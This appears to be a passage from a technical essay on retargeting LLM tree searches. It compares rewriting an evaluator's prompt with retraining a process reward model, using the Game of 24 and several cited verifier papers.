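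Saving the proposer's steps isolates the evaluator, but a designer who wants the search to succeed may need to change the proposer's prompt too. In Tree of Thoughts, that prompt doesn't mention 24, but its worked example lists only eight of the possible next steps, of which there are 22 if we include those that give negative numbers or fractions. A model that imitates the example will omit many steps and may mostly list those useful for making 24. If it leaves out 4 × 4 = 16, the evaluator can't rate that step. Adding the new target to the proposer's prompt could make the step more likely to appear.

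Some goals require changing the proposer's prompt as well as the evaluator's. Suppose the game allows powers and the target is 246. The numbers 4, 4 and 10 can make it, because $4^4 - 10 = 246$, but without powers they can't make anything above 160. A rewritten rating prompt could explain powers and lead the model to give $4^4 = 256$ the highest rating. But a proposer whose examples show only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division would probably never suggest that step.

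## What does it take to give a trained verifier a new goal?

A designer can start giving a prompted evaluator a new goal by editing its prompt. Most trained verifiers don't take the goal as input, so the designer has to retrain the verifier on new labels or use a different one. Language models can now produce the labels, which is much cheaper than having people label every step, but someone still has to define the labels and check them. A designer who expects the goal to change often can instead train a verifier once to read its criterion as text, then change the goal by rewriting that text.

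### The steps of retraining

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure in *VersaPRM* to build a PRM that works in 14 subjects. Existing math PRMs barely helped outside math. With 16 solutions per question, weighting votes by a Qwen math PRM's scores beat a plain majority vote by 4.8 points in math, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

Zeng and colleagues began by writing a page of label definitions, under which a step is bad if it is wrong, hard to verify or off-topic, or if it leads to a dead end. Retraining a verifier can therefore begin with a written criterion, as prompting does.

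The solutions to be labeled came from a small Llama model, which wrote 16 for each of 5,750 questions. Of these solutions, 84,098 passed a filter for length and format. For each one, a larger Llama model read the definitions, the correct answer and the solution, then marked the first bad step. This produced 487,380 step labels with one call per solution. Monte Carlo labeling with eight continuations per step would have taken about 3.9 million continuations.

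The group checked 90 of the labeled solutions by hand. They agreed with the labeler on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer from the labeler's prompt, agreement on passed solutions fell to 7%. They removed both at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

They trained the verifier with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On separate law questions, the new verifier improved on a majority vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the Qwen math PRM.

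Held-out accuracy is harder to interpret when the goal changes. In the Game of 24, with 4, 4 and 10 left, a verifier that is perfect for a target of 24 scores 80% for a target of 26 before any retraining, because only two of the ten correct ratings differ. The test set should therefore include many cases whose correct ratings differ between the old and new goals.

The last step is to use the verifier in the search. Zeng and colleagues' verifier did better than a math PRM in both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Some settings may still need adjusting. The best way to combine step scores can depend on how the labels were made, and a search that stops at a score of 0.9, as in ReST-MCTS, may stop too early or too late if the new verifier's scores run higher or lower.

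### What labels cost, and what cheap ones lose

The number of labels ranges from 8,000 for ThinkPRM to 800,000 for PRM800K, but Khalifa and colleagues could train ThinkPRM with so few partly because they used PRM800K's human labels to filter their data.

Human effort can also go into demonstrations. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier for web agents, which are models that operate websites. Annotators attended a three-hour training session, then wrote tasks and recorded how to complete them. Ten reviewers checked the results. Language models supplied wrong actions to compare with the human ones, producing about 40,000 pairs.

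Labels that take less work to produce tend to make a weaker verifier. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) compared label sources by training the same 1.5B Qwen model on each and measuring how well it found errors on ProcessBench. The average F1 was 41.1 with PRM800K, about 36 with the paper's own generated labels, and 26.6 with Math-Shepherd's.

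Errors in step labels may do more damage outside math. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of verifier for the same 14 subjects, with step labels from a Llama model. Verifiers that wrote out a check and judged the whole solution improved results in every subject. Those that wrote out a check of each step had done well in math but were not competitive here.

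One explanation is that a stepwise verifier's mistakes accumulate. If it correctly approves each sound step 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it approves every step of a sound 20-step solution only 54% of the time. A verifier that stops at the first mistake also rejects solutions in which the mistake is later corrected. Lee and colleagues also kept only written checks that agreed with the labels, which left 94,156 stepwise checks against 171,780 for whole solutions and changed the mix of solution lengths. For a new subject with machine-made labels, a designer may get a better verifier by training on final-answer labels than on step labels, at least for choosing among finished solutions.

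### Starting over, fine-tuning or swapping

Even a verifier trained "from scratch" normally starts from a general language model, but training can also start from an existing verifier. Zeng and colleagues tried both with Llama, and starting from a math PRM gave better results in math and similar results elsewhere. Updating all the weights worked less well than LoRA, possibly because the model overfitted. A verifier that started from a Qwen math model also did worse, which they attribute to that model's weaker general knowledge.

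Swapping in a ready-made verifier needs no training, but someone must already have built one for the goal, and it has to work on the proposer's attempts. Xia and colleagues' verifier did much worse on tool queries when the attempts came from a different model than the one it had learned from. A large change of subject can also hurt performance. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* trained a PRM on symbolic logic and tested it on math, where its scores were low but improved as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples.

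The broad goal for all these verifiers was still correct reasoning, and only the subject changed. In that case, it helps if old skills survive fine-tuning. But if the target changes from 24 to 26, any remaining preference for 24 is an error.

The closest evidence on how a pretrained model's preferences survive reward training comes from reward models that score general answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

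Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models on identical data. The difference between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The difference became small with about 100,000 preference pairs, but models built on Qwen still differed from both. Two models from another group differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, although that group's method deliberately preserved the original model's language abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

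These results show that a verifier's initial weights can keep influencing its scores where the labels give little guidance. This doesn't mean its old goal would persist if the labels directly contradicted it, because the training data may hardly have addressed the preferences these results concern.

### What labels convey and what they leave open

People can often recognize what they want without being able to define it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research program on this idea. Its first assumption is that a model can learn people's intentions from feedback, much as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without a written definition of either. Some intentions may have no simple definition, and examples may be the only way to specify them. The second assumption is that judging a result is often easier than producing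 it, so people can label work they couldn't do themselves.

Other goals are better expressed in words. In an example from Leike and colleagues, asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than demonstrating the wish by making coffee at eight for several days.

Examples can also be turned into written criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes OpenRubrics, a method that does this by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPRA*, did something similar for agents that enter data science competitions. They gave a language model past attempts, along with whether each had ranked high or low, and it listed what the strong ones did well and the weak ones did badly. It then condensed 519 of these observations into 17 criteria, such as whether an agent changes its approach when experiments stop improving.

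A prompted Claude model used these and two further criteria to supervise an agent as it worked. On the 38 competitions the criteria came from, supervision raised the agent's best result by 8.2 percentile points on average. The method also outperformed DataPRM, a trained verifier, though DataPRM has only 4 billion weights. Naik and colleagues had used the rankings much like labels, but to write text instead of changing weights. A method like this can capture only the patterns that the model detects and describes.

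Labels can also fit more than one goal, as the red doors do in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example. Leike and colleagues discuss an extreme case from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a goal from behavior: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, because every action is then equally good. Labels rule out that reward by marking some answers as better than others, but they can't distinguish between two goals that agree on every labeled example.

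If the better answers in a training set are usually longer, a verifier could fit most of the labels by rewarding length. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives results from RM-Bench, a test with an easy setting and a hard one. In the hard setting, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed and neatly formatted. Skywork-Reward, a leading model trained on preferences, chose correctly 89.3% of the time in the easy setting but only 52.6% in the hard one, where guessing would score 50%. More labels of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix this. The training set needs examples where the more accurate answer is shorter or less neatly formatted.

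### Teaching a verifier to read its criterion

Leike and colleagues also proposed making written instructions an input to the reward model, so that one model could serve many goals. They expected such a model to generalize better and more predictably. They thought instructions sent through a separate channel would be easier to protect than instructions that reach an agent through its environment.

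A criterion-reading verifier has the same form as a prompted evaluator, $f(x;\ \text{weights},\ \text{criterion})$, but its developers have trained the weights on many criteria so that it learns to apply whatever criterion it is given. The text supplied at run time determines the goal.

Putting a criterion in the input isn't enough, because the verifier learns to read it only if reading it helps predict the labels. For a candidate $x$, criterion $c$ and label $y$, the most that reading can reduce the average cross-entropy loss is

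$$I(y;c\mid x)=H(y\mid x)-H(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $H(y\mid x)$ is the lowest average loss a verifier can reach when it sees only the candidate, and $H(y\mid x,c)$ is the lowest it can reach when it also sees the criterion.

Of the ten steps from 4, 4 and 10 in the earlier example, eight are bad for both targets, 24 and 26, so a verifier can learn their labels without reading the target. If the two targets are equally common in training, the other two steps are each good half the time. A verifier that ignores the target can do no better than score them 0.5, at a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$ each. Its average loss over the ten steps is 0.14, which a verifier that reads the target can reduce to zero.

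The verifier that ignores the target still gets 90% of the labels right on average, because it labels eight of the ten steps correctly and can guess the other two with even odds. High accuracy across many criteria is therefore weak evidence that a verifier uses those criteria.

### RewardAnything and unseen principles

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, such as avoiding jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Four strong language models scored and ranked the answers under each principle, and a program kept the longest ranking that enough of the models supported. Two people also checked each benchmark ranking. The training set had only about 4,000 ranked lists, none of them checked by hand.

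The verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a question and a list of answers, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the answers. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. It wrote several evaluations of each list, and training made the ones that earned more reward more likely. Most of the reward was for agreeing with the four models' ranking, with a larger penalty for reversing two answers of very different quality than two of similar quality. The rest was for a complete, consistent format.

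| Evaluator | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| The same, trained by imitating the correct evaluations | 62.3% |
| The same, trained and tested without the principles | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |

Training raised the small model almost to the level of GPT-4.1. Imitating examples made it perform worse than prompting alone, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the model memorizing the examples.

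The version of the verifier without principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, so 67.4% is a fairer baseline than 50% for judging whether the verifier follows its criterion. It probably beat chance because the answers were all written to follow the principle, and stronger models tended to follow it better. Adding the principles raised accuracy by 14.5 points, which is good evidence that the verifier uses them. Ranking the same answers under opposite principles would be a more direct test.

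The benchmark's 50 new principles are also fairly similar to those used in training, since all 200 come from one collection and concern the quality of text. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that helped set the correct rankings, which may have raised its score.

### When the verifier writes the criterion

A verifier can also write its own criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to do this. Given a question and one or more answers, it writes principles for judging the answers, critiques each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10.

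Asking GPT-4o to write its own principles did not improve its accuracy on difficult chat questions, which was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with them. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They therefore trained a 27B Gemma model to write better principles. They first trained it on evaluations that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when its scores matched the labels and −1 otherwise. For several answers, a match meant giving the best one the top score.

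The trained model averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks, or 67.5 without the principles. Liu and colleagues also had it evaluate each set of answers 32 times, writing new principles each time, and added up the scores. This raised the average to 71.0. Using a second model to discard weak evaluations raised it further to 72.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o.

The principles are readable text, but the model writes them, not the designer. Training rewarded the model for principles that led it to the labeled answer, so the goal came from the preference labels, much as it does for an ordinary trained verifier. A user who wanted a different goal would have to supply their own principles.

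Later work separates criteria by how precisely they can be checked. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a trained model writes the criteria, and a judge applies hard rules first, such as a required format, then uses broader principles to break ties. About 41% of pairs tied on the hard rules, and in those the judge chose the preferred answer only 58 to 59% of the time using the principles. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction and has a judge compare answers on one criterion at a time, ignoring everything else. Such comparisons could help a designer see which criteria a verifier follows.

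### Checklists in search

Kim and colleagues' verifier for web agents, Web-Shepherd, brings a written criterion into search itself. It first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. For each action the agent might take next, it writes feedback and judges whether each item is done, in progress or not done. If $p_l^{\text{yes}}$ and $p_l^{\text{prog}}$ are the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "in progress" for item $l$, the score for an action on a checklist of $L$ items is

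$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(p_l^{\text{yes}}+0.5\,p_l^{\text{prog}}\right)$$

If a checklist has two items, and the verifier is certain that the first is done and the second is in progress, the score is 0.75. A new instruction produces a new checklist, so the goal changes without retraining.

Kim and colleagues tested the verifier on 165 web tasks. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions and the agent took the one with the highest score.

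| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, no checklist | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, with checklist | 24.2% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B), with checklist | 34.5% |

Without a checklist, the prompted evaluator made the agent worse. With the checklist it no longer did harm, but only the trained verifier clearly improved the agent. Evaluations by a 3B version of the verifier also cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini's, so the savings could cover the cost of training over many searches. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and stronger prompted models might do much better with the same checklist. *WebOperator* (2025) later used a checklist-based verifier of this kind in a tree search, to rank actions before the agent took any of them.

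Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the 3B verifier that gave only a score. They used the common Bradley–Terry method, which trains a model to score the better of two options higher. This version had the same data and checklists as the full version, but it made little use of the checklists and did worse, especially on websites unlike those in training. This is possibly because the better action in each pair came from a person and the worse one from a model, so a verifier could often tell them apart without reading the checklist. The full version had to write a judgment based on the checklist.

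Even a verifier that follows its checklist closely needs a correct checklist. Web-Shepherd sometimes listed subgoals that were impossible on the website, such as applying a filter that didn't exist.

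## Is retraining a verifier a weaker form of retargeting than rewriting a prompt?

Retraining a verifier usually takes more work than rewriting a prompt and makes the new goal harder to read. But it can redirect a search just as completely, and can direct it toward some goals that prompting can't. Whether retraining is "weaker" depends on whether the comparison is about effort, readability, or the range of goals it can set.

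The argument that it is weaker starts from Wentworth's idea that retargeting means passing a different goal to the same search. It has three premises:

1. Retargeting means giving an unchanged search a new goal.
2. A prompt is an input, so rewriting it leaves the system unchanged.
3. Retraining alters the verifier's weights, so it builds a new system.

If all three are true, rewriting a prompt retargets a search, while retraining only replaces one search with another.

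### What stays unchanged?

Wentworth uses "retargeting" more loosely than this argument does. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposes finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a goal the network already represents. He describes this as rewiring the search or setting its input, and expects that developers would have to do it repeatedly while the network was still training. Rewiring changes the inside of a trained system, so such a change can still count as retargeting in his usage.

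A prompt is only an input to the language model. The search rule receives scores, not the prompt, and a new prompt changes the function that produces those scores. What counts as an input also depends on the program, which may load both the prompt and the weights from files when it starts.

The main objection is to the claim that retraining builds a new system. A search can be written as

$$y=\text{Search}(p, V, x)$$

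where $p$ is the proposer, $V$ is the evaluator, $x$ is the problem and $y$ is the solution the search returns. Rewriting the prompt replaces one $V$ with another, and so does retraining. The proposer and the search procedure stay the same in both cases. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* relies on this when it runs the searches from Tree of Thoughts with a learned value function.

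Whether the search is "unchanged" therefore depends on where someone draws its boundary:

| What counts as the search | After rewriting the prompt | After retraining the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Search rule and proposer | Unchanged | Unchanged, if the proposer has its own weights |
| Search rule, proposer and evaluator's weights | Unchanged | Changed |
| All of these and the evaluator's prompt | Changed | Changed |

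The argument works only if the search includes the evaluator's weights but not its prompt. That boundary makes sense for a prompted evaluator, because the same weights can rate steps toward 24 or 26, depending on the prompt. But the weights of a verifier trained for one goal contain both the goal and the ability to pursue it. Counting them as part of the search makes it impossible, by definition, to change the goal without changing the search.

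Retargeting can also require retraining more than the evaluator. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) describes a Game of 24 system with policy and value networks trained on 1,225 games. The policy network helps propose steps, so changing the target to 26 would probably mean retraining it as well as the value network.

### How small is the change?

We can also compare the two methods by the size of the change. The essay *The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target and it still optimizes. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers can give it a new destination. A tree is somewhere between the robot and a ball rolling into a valley, which generally isn't retargetable, because giving the tree's leaves a new shape would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells.

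Rewriting a prompt resembles changing the robot's memory, while retraining a verifier resembles changing the tree. Turning "24" into "26" in the prompt changes one character. Even a new 1,000-token prompt, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, contains at most about 16,600 bits. A verifier with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, and retraining may change many of them.

But a designer could train one verifier for the target 24 and another for 26, then retarget the search by changing a one-bit setting that selects between them. The designer would still have to train the second verifier, but would do it earlier. Similarly, a prompted evaluator can switch targets so easily because its developers had already trained it on a great deal of arithmetic. The size of the final change mostly reflects how much work someone did in advance. Prompting's advantage here is that this earlier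 work covers many goals that nobody specifically prepared for.

### Retargetability through a parameter

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition that doesn't depend on where the system's boundary is. Their subject is why many AI agents might seek power, but the definition covers any procedure that makes choices depending on a parameter $\theta$. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome from the set $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameters such that, for every $\theta$,

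$$f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

In other words, whenever a setting favors $A$, the rearranged setting favors $B$. In one of their examples, Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and he chooses the outcome with the highest utility. If the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes him choose the cherry. A player who runs into the ghost whatever the utilities are isn't retargetable.

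In the Game of 24 with 4, 4 and 10 left, let $A$ be the step 10 − 4 = 6 and $B$ the step 4 × 4 = 16. At least three things can serve as the parameter:

- **The scores.** Swapping the scores of the two steps makes the search keep the other one.
- **The prompt.** The parameter is either a prompt for 24 or a prompt for 26, and $\phi$ exchanges them.
- **The weights.** The parameter is either a set of weights trained for 24 or a set trained for 26, and $\phi$ exchanges the complete sets. (Shuffling the individual weights would generally ruin the verifier.)

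All three satisfy the definition as long as each evaluator ranks its own target's step higher. The definition doesn't depend on how many resources a change takes or whether it is made to text or weights, so it gives no reason to call retraining weaker. Turner and Tadepalli's results also cover choosing the best of several randomly drawn options, and any other choice that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Best-of-N is such a procedure, wherever its scores come from.

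The proposer can still prevent retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room. Rewarding it for reaching other rooms can't retarget it, because it never gets there to receive the reward. Similarly, if a proposer never writes 4 × 4 = 16, a search can't choose that step, however highly the evaluator would score it.

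The definition does support part of the original argument. For these agents, Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process. Someone who retrains a verifier with different labels is therefore retargeting the process that trained it. The finished verifier can't be retargeted through its input if it has no input for the target.

Moving a search away from its old goal is also much easier than moving it to the intended one. Suppose one of the ten possible steps from 4, 4 and 10 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0. Nine of the ten ways to assign these scores move the search away from 10 − 4 = 6, but only one makes it choose 4 × 4 = 16.

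### Do goal-specific heuristics block retargeting?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Shah questioned how much a new goal would accomplish by itself. He argued that whether a system considers ten plans or a million, most of the work could lie in deciding which plans to consider. Results on the Game of 24 offer some support. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) paired language-model proposers with simulated evaluators of fixed accuracy, then paired language-model evaluators with simulated proposers. Larger models were much better proposers, but models with 8, 27 and 70 billion weights were almost equally good as evaluators. Retraining the evaluator or rewriting its prompt leaves the proposer's bias toward 24 in place.

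Shah also objected that retargeting a search like A* requires a new heuristic as well as a new goal. He thought it unclear how to change the heuristic, since heuristics are so specific to the goal.

Wentworth replied that a general method, *relaxation*, can generate them. It drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the same calculation works for any exit. In an example from *What’s General-Purpose Search*, someone planning a shopping trip first finds a free hour, ignoring everything else, and then chooses a shop to fit it.

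Shah then distinguished two kinds of system. The first sets itself subgoals and calls a search routine to solve each one. The second is itself a search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth said he had roughly the first kind in mind and would change only the outermost search's goal. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but he still expected real systems to be more specialized. By the end, they disagreed mostly about what kind of system training produces.

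Another commenter made the case for specialization with Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search can serve different goals, but its heuristics for judging positions are specialized for winning. If someone wanted it to maximize its pawns instead, those heuristics would no longer help, and neither would its tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take a separate learning process. (The exact goal was to maximize the largest number of pawns the player ever has, which is trivial because a player can never gain a pawn. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end would be a better example.)

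The developers of the chess engine Fairy-Stockfish adapted Stockfish to play many chess variants, including ones with user-defined rules, and it plays almost all the supported variants very well. But each variant is a complete game with its own ways to win, and a new one may still need a new way to judge positions. Fairy-Stockfish therefore supports the commenter's claim that the search is reusable, but it doesn't show that the heuristics are.

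A trained PRM is more like Stockfish's position judgments than like straight-line distance in a maze, because its score combines the goal and the heuristic, so nobody can change one and keep the other. If the target in the Game of 24 changed to 26, most of an old PRM's ratings would still be right, but the ones that decide the game would be wrong. A small program in *The ground of optimization* shows how changing the goal can fail even when the goal is visible. The program finds the square root of two by repeatedly moving a guess down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$. The number 2 appears in one line that calculates the objective and in another that calculates its slope. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the objective has no effect, because the program uses only the slope to move and to decide when to stop. Making the same change in the slope retargets the program to the square root of three.

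These objections are much weaker against retraining. Retraining is the separate learning process that the Stockfish commenter thought necessary, and it produces a heuristic along with the goal. A prompted evaluator also produces a heuristic for the new goal, using the goal's description and what the model has already learned. This works less well if the model hasn't learned enough about the task. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* argues for a learned value function partly for this reason, and reports that its learned evaluators outperformed a prompted GPT-3.5 at evaluation. Retraining may therefore be the stronger method when a new goal needs specialized heuristics.

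The problem disappears when a search doesn't need heuristics. Chen, Wang and colleagues listed every solution to their puzzles with a program that tries all the combinations and takes the target as an argument, so changing that one number retargets it completely. The method is practical because four numbers allow at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences of steps, whereas a search for a mathematical proof has far too many possibilities to try.

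### Changing 24 to 26 in three systems

The rating prompt used by Chen, Wang and colleagues needs fewer edits to retarget than the original one from Tree of Thoughts, because the ratings in its three worked examples happen to suit both targets. A designer would have to change its opening line, the calculation that ends in 24 and a remark about not reaching 24, as well as the separate prompt that checks the final answer.

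The prompt that combines three steps into one expression also has five examples that all make 24. The smaller models often repeated these examples instead of combining the steps they had just taken. A small model could therefore return an example solution for 24 even if the evaluator had chosen the right steps for 26.

For a trained PRM without a target in its input, the change begins with the reward. In *Everything of Thoughts*, a finished game earns 1 if it makes 24 from each number used once, and −1 otherwise. Suppose a designer uses these rewards as labels and trains a value function with the squared-error loss from *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*:

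$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(v_\phi(s_t)-z_t\right)^2\right]$$

$v_\phi(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the state after $t$ steps, and $z_t$ is its label. The best prediction is the average label, which is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ if a fraction $q$ of the games that pass through the state succeed. The table gives the best predictions for two states, with invented frequencies for the proposer's last step.

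| Numbers left | Proposer's last step | Value for 24 | Value for 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Multiplies them 80% of the time | 0.6 | −1 |
| 10 and 16 | Adds them 30% of the time | −1 | −0.4 |

Changing the number in the reward reverses the order of the two states, but only after the designer relabels the games and retrains the verifier. If the designer saved the finished games, a program can relabel them without generating new ones. But a proposer trained to make 24 may rarely have added 10 and 16, so the old games may contain few successes for 26. Some of the old puzzles may also have no solution for 26. The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8, for example, can make 24 but nothing higher.

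If a verifier takes its criterion as input and was trained on many targets, as in Countdown, a designer can retarget it by changing the number in its input, without changing its weights. The verifier then applies the new target to both partial and finished solutions. The designer still has to check that the two decisive ratings reverse.

This verifier is trained, but it takes a new goal the same way a prompted evaluator does. The original argument is about whether the finished evaluator accepts the goal as an input, not whether it was trained to evaluate.

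### Five senses of "weaker"

| Sense | Rewriting a prompt | Retraining a verifier | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed | Editing and testing | Labeling, training and testing | Usually retraining |
| Range of goals | What words can express and the model can apply | What labels can convey and the weights can learn | Prompting, in principle |
| Fidelity to the new goal | Depends on the model and the wording | Depends on the labels and the starting weights | Neither in general |
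| Reversibility | Restore the old text | Restore the old weights | Neither, if someone kept a copy |
| Readability | The stated goal is in the prompt | The stated goal is in the labeling instructions, if at all | Retraining |

Retraining is slower for a single change, but a small verifier may be cheaper to run afterward. If retraining costs $R$, and each search costs $c_p$ with a prompted evaluator and $c_v$ with the verifier, retraining pays for itself after

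$$n=\frac{R}{c_p-c_v}$$

searches. For example, if retraining costs \$500 and reduces the cost of a search from 10 cents to 1 cent, it pays for itself after about 5,600 searches. A designer who changes the goal every thousand searches would do better with a prompt, while one who keeps it for a year might prefer to retrain.

Retraining can in principle reach a wider range of goals than prompting. If training can perfectly reproduce a prompt's effect in the weights, retraining can reach every goal that prompting can, and it can also teach the model something new. In practice, the range is narrower because retraining requires suitable labels. If a prompted model supplies the labels, it must already be able to apply the goal.

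The evidence doesn't show whether a model follows a new goal more faithfully when its prompt is rewritten or when it is retrained. Strong recent judges mostly follow an explicit new criterion, but a weaker one often gave the same verdict after the criterion was reversed. Retrained models can keep preferences from their original weights where the labels give little guidance. The error rates for the two methods aren't comparable because the experiments tested different tasks and different kinds of change.

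Both methods are easy to reverse if the designer saved the old prompt or the old weights. Saved weights can be the safer option, because if a company hosts the prompted model and later replaces it, restoring the old prompt no longer restores the old evaluator. But if the proposer and evaluator share weights, restoring the old weights also undoes any later improvement in the proposer.

A prompt is easier to read than a set of weights, though it shows only the stated goal, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Retraining can start from an equally readable document, such as Zeng and colleagues' page of label definitions. But editing that page after training doesn't change the verifier's scores until someone relabels the data and retrains the verifier.
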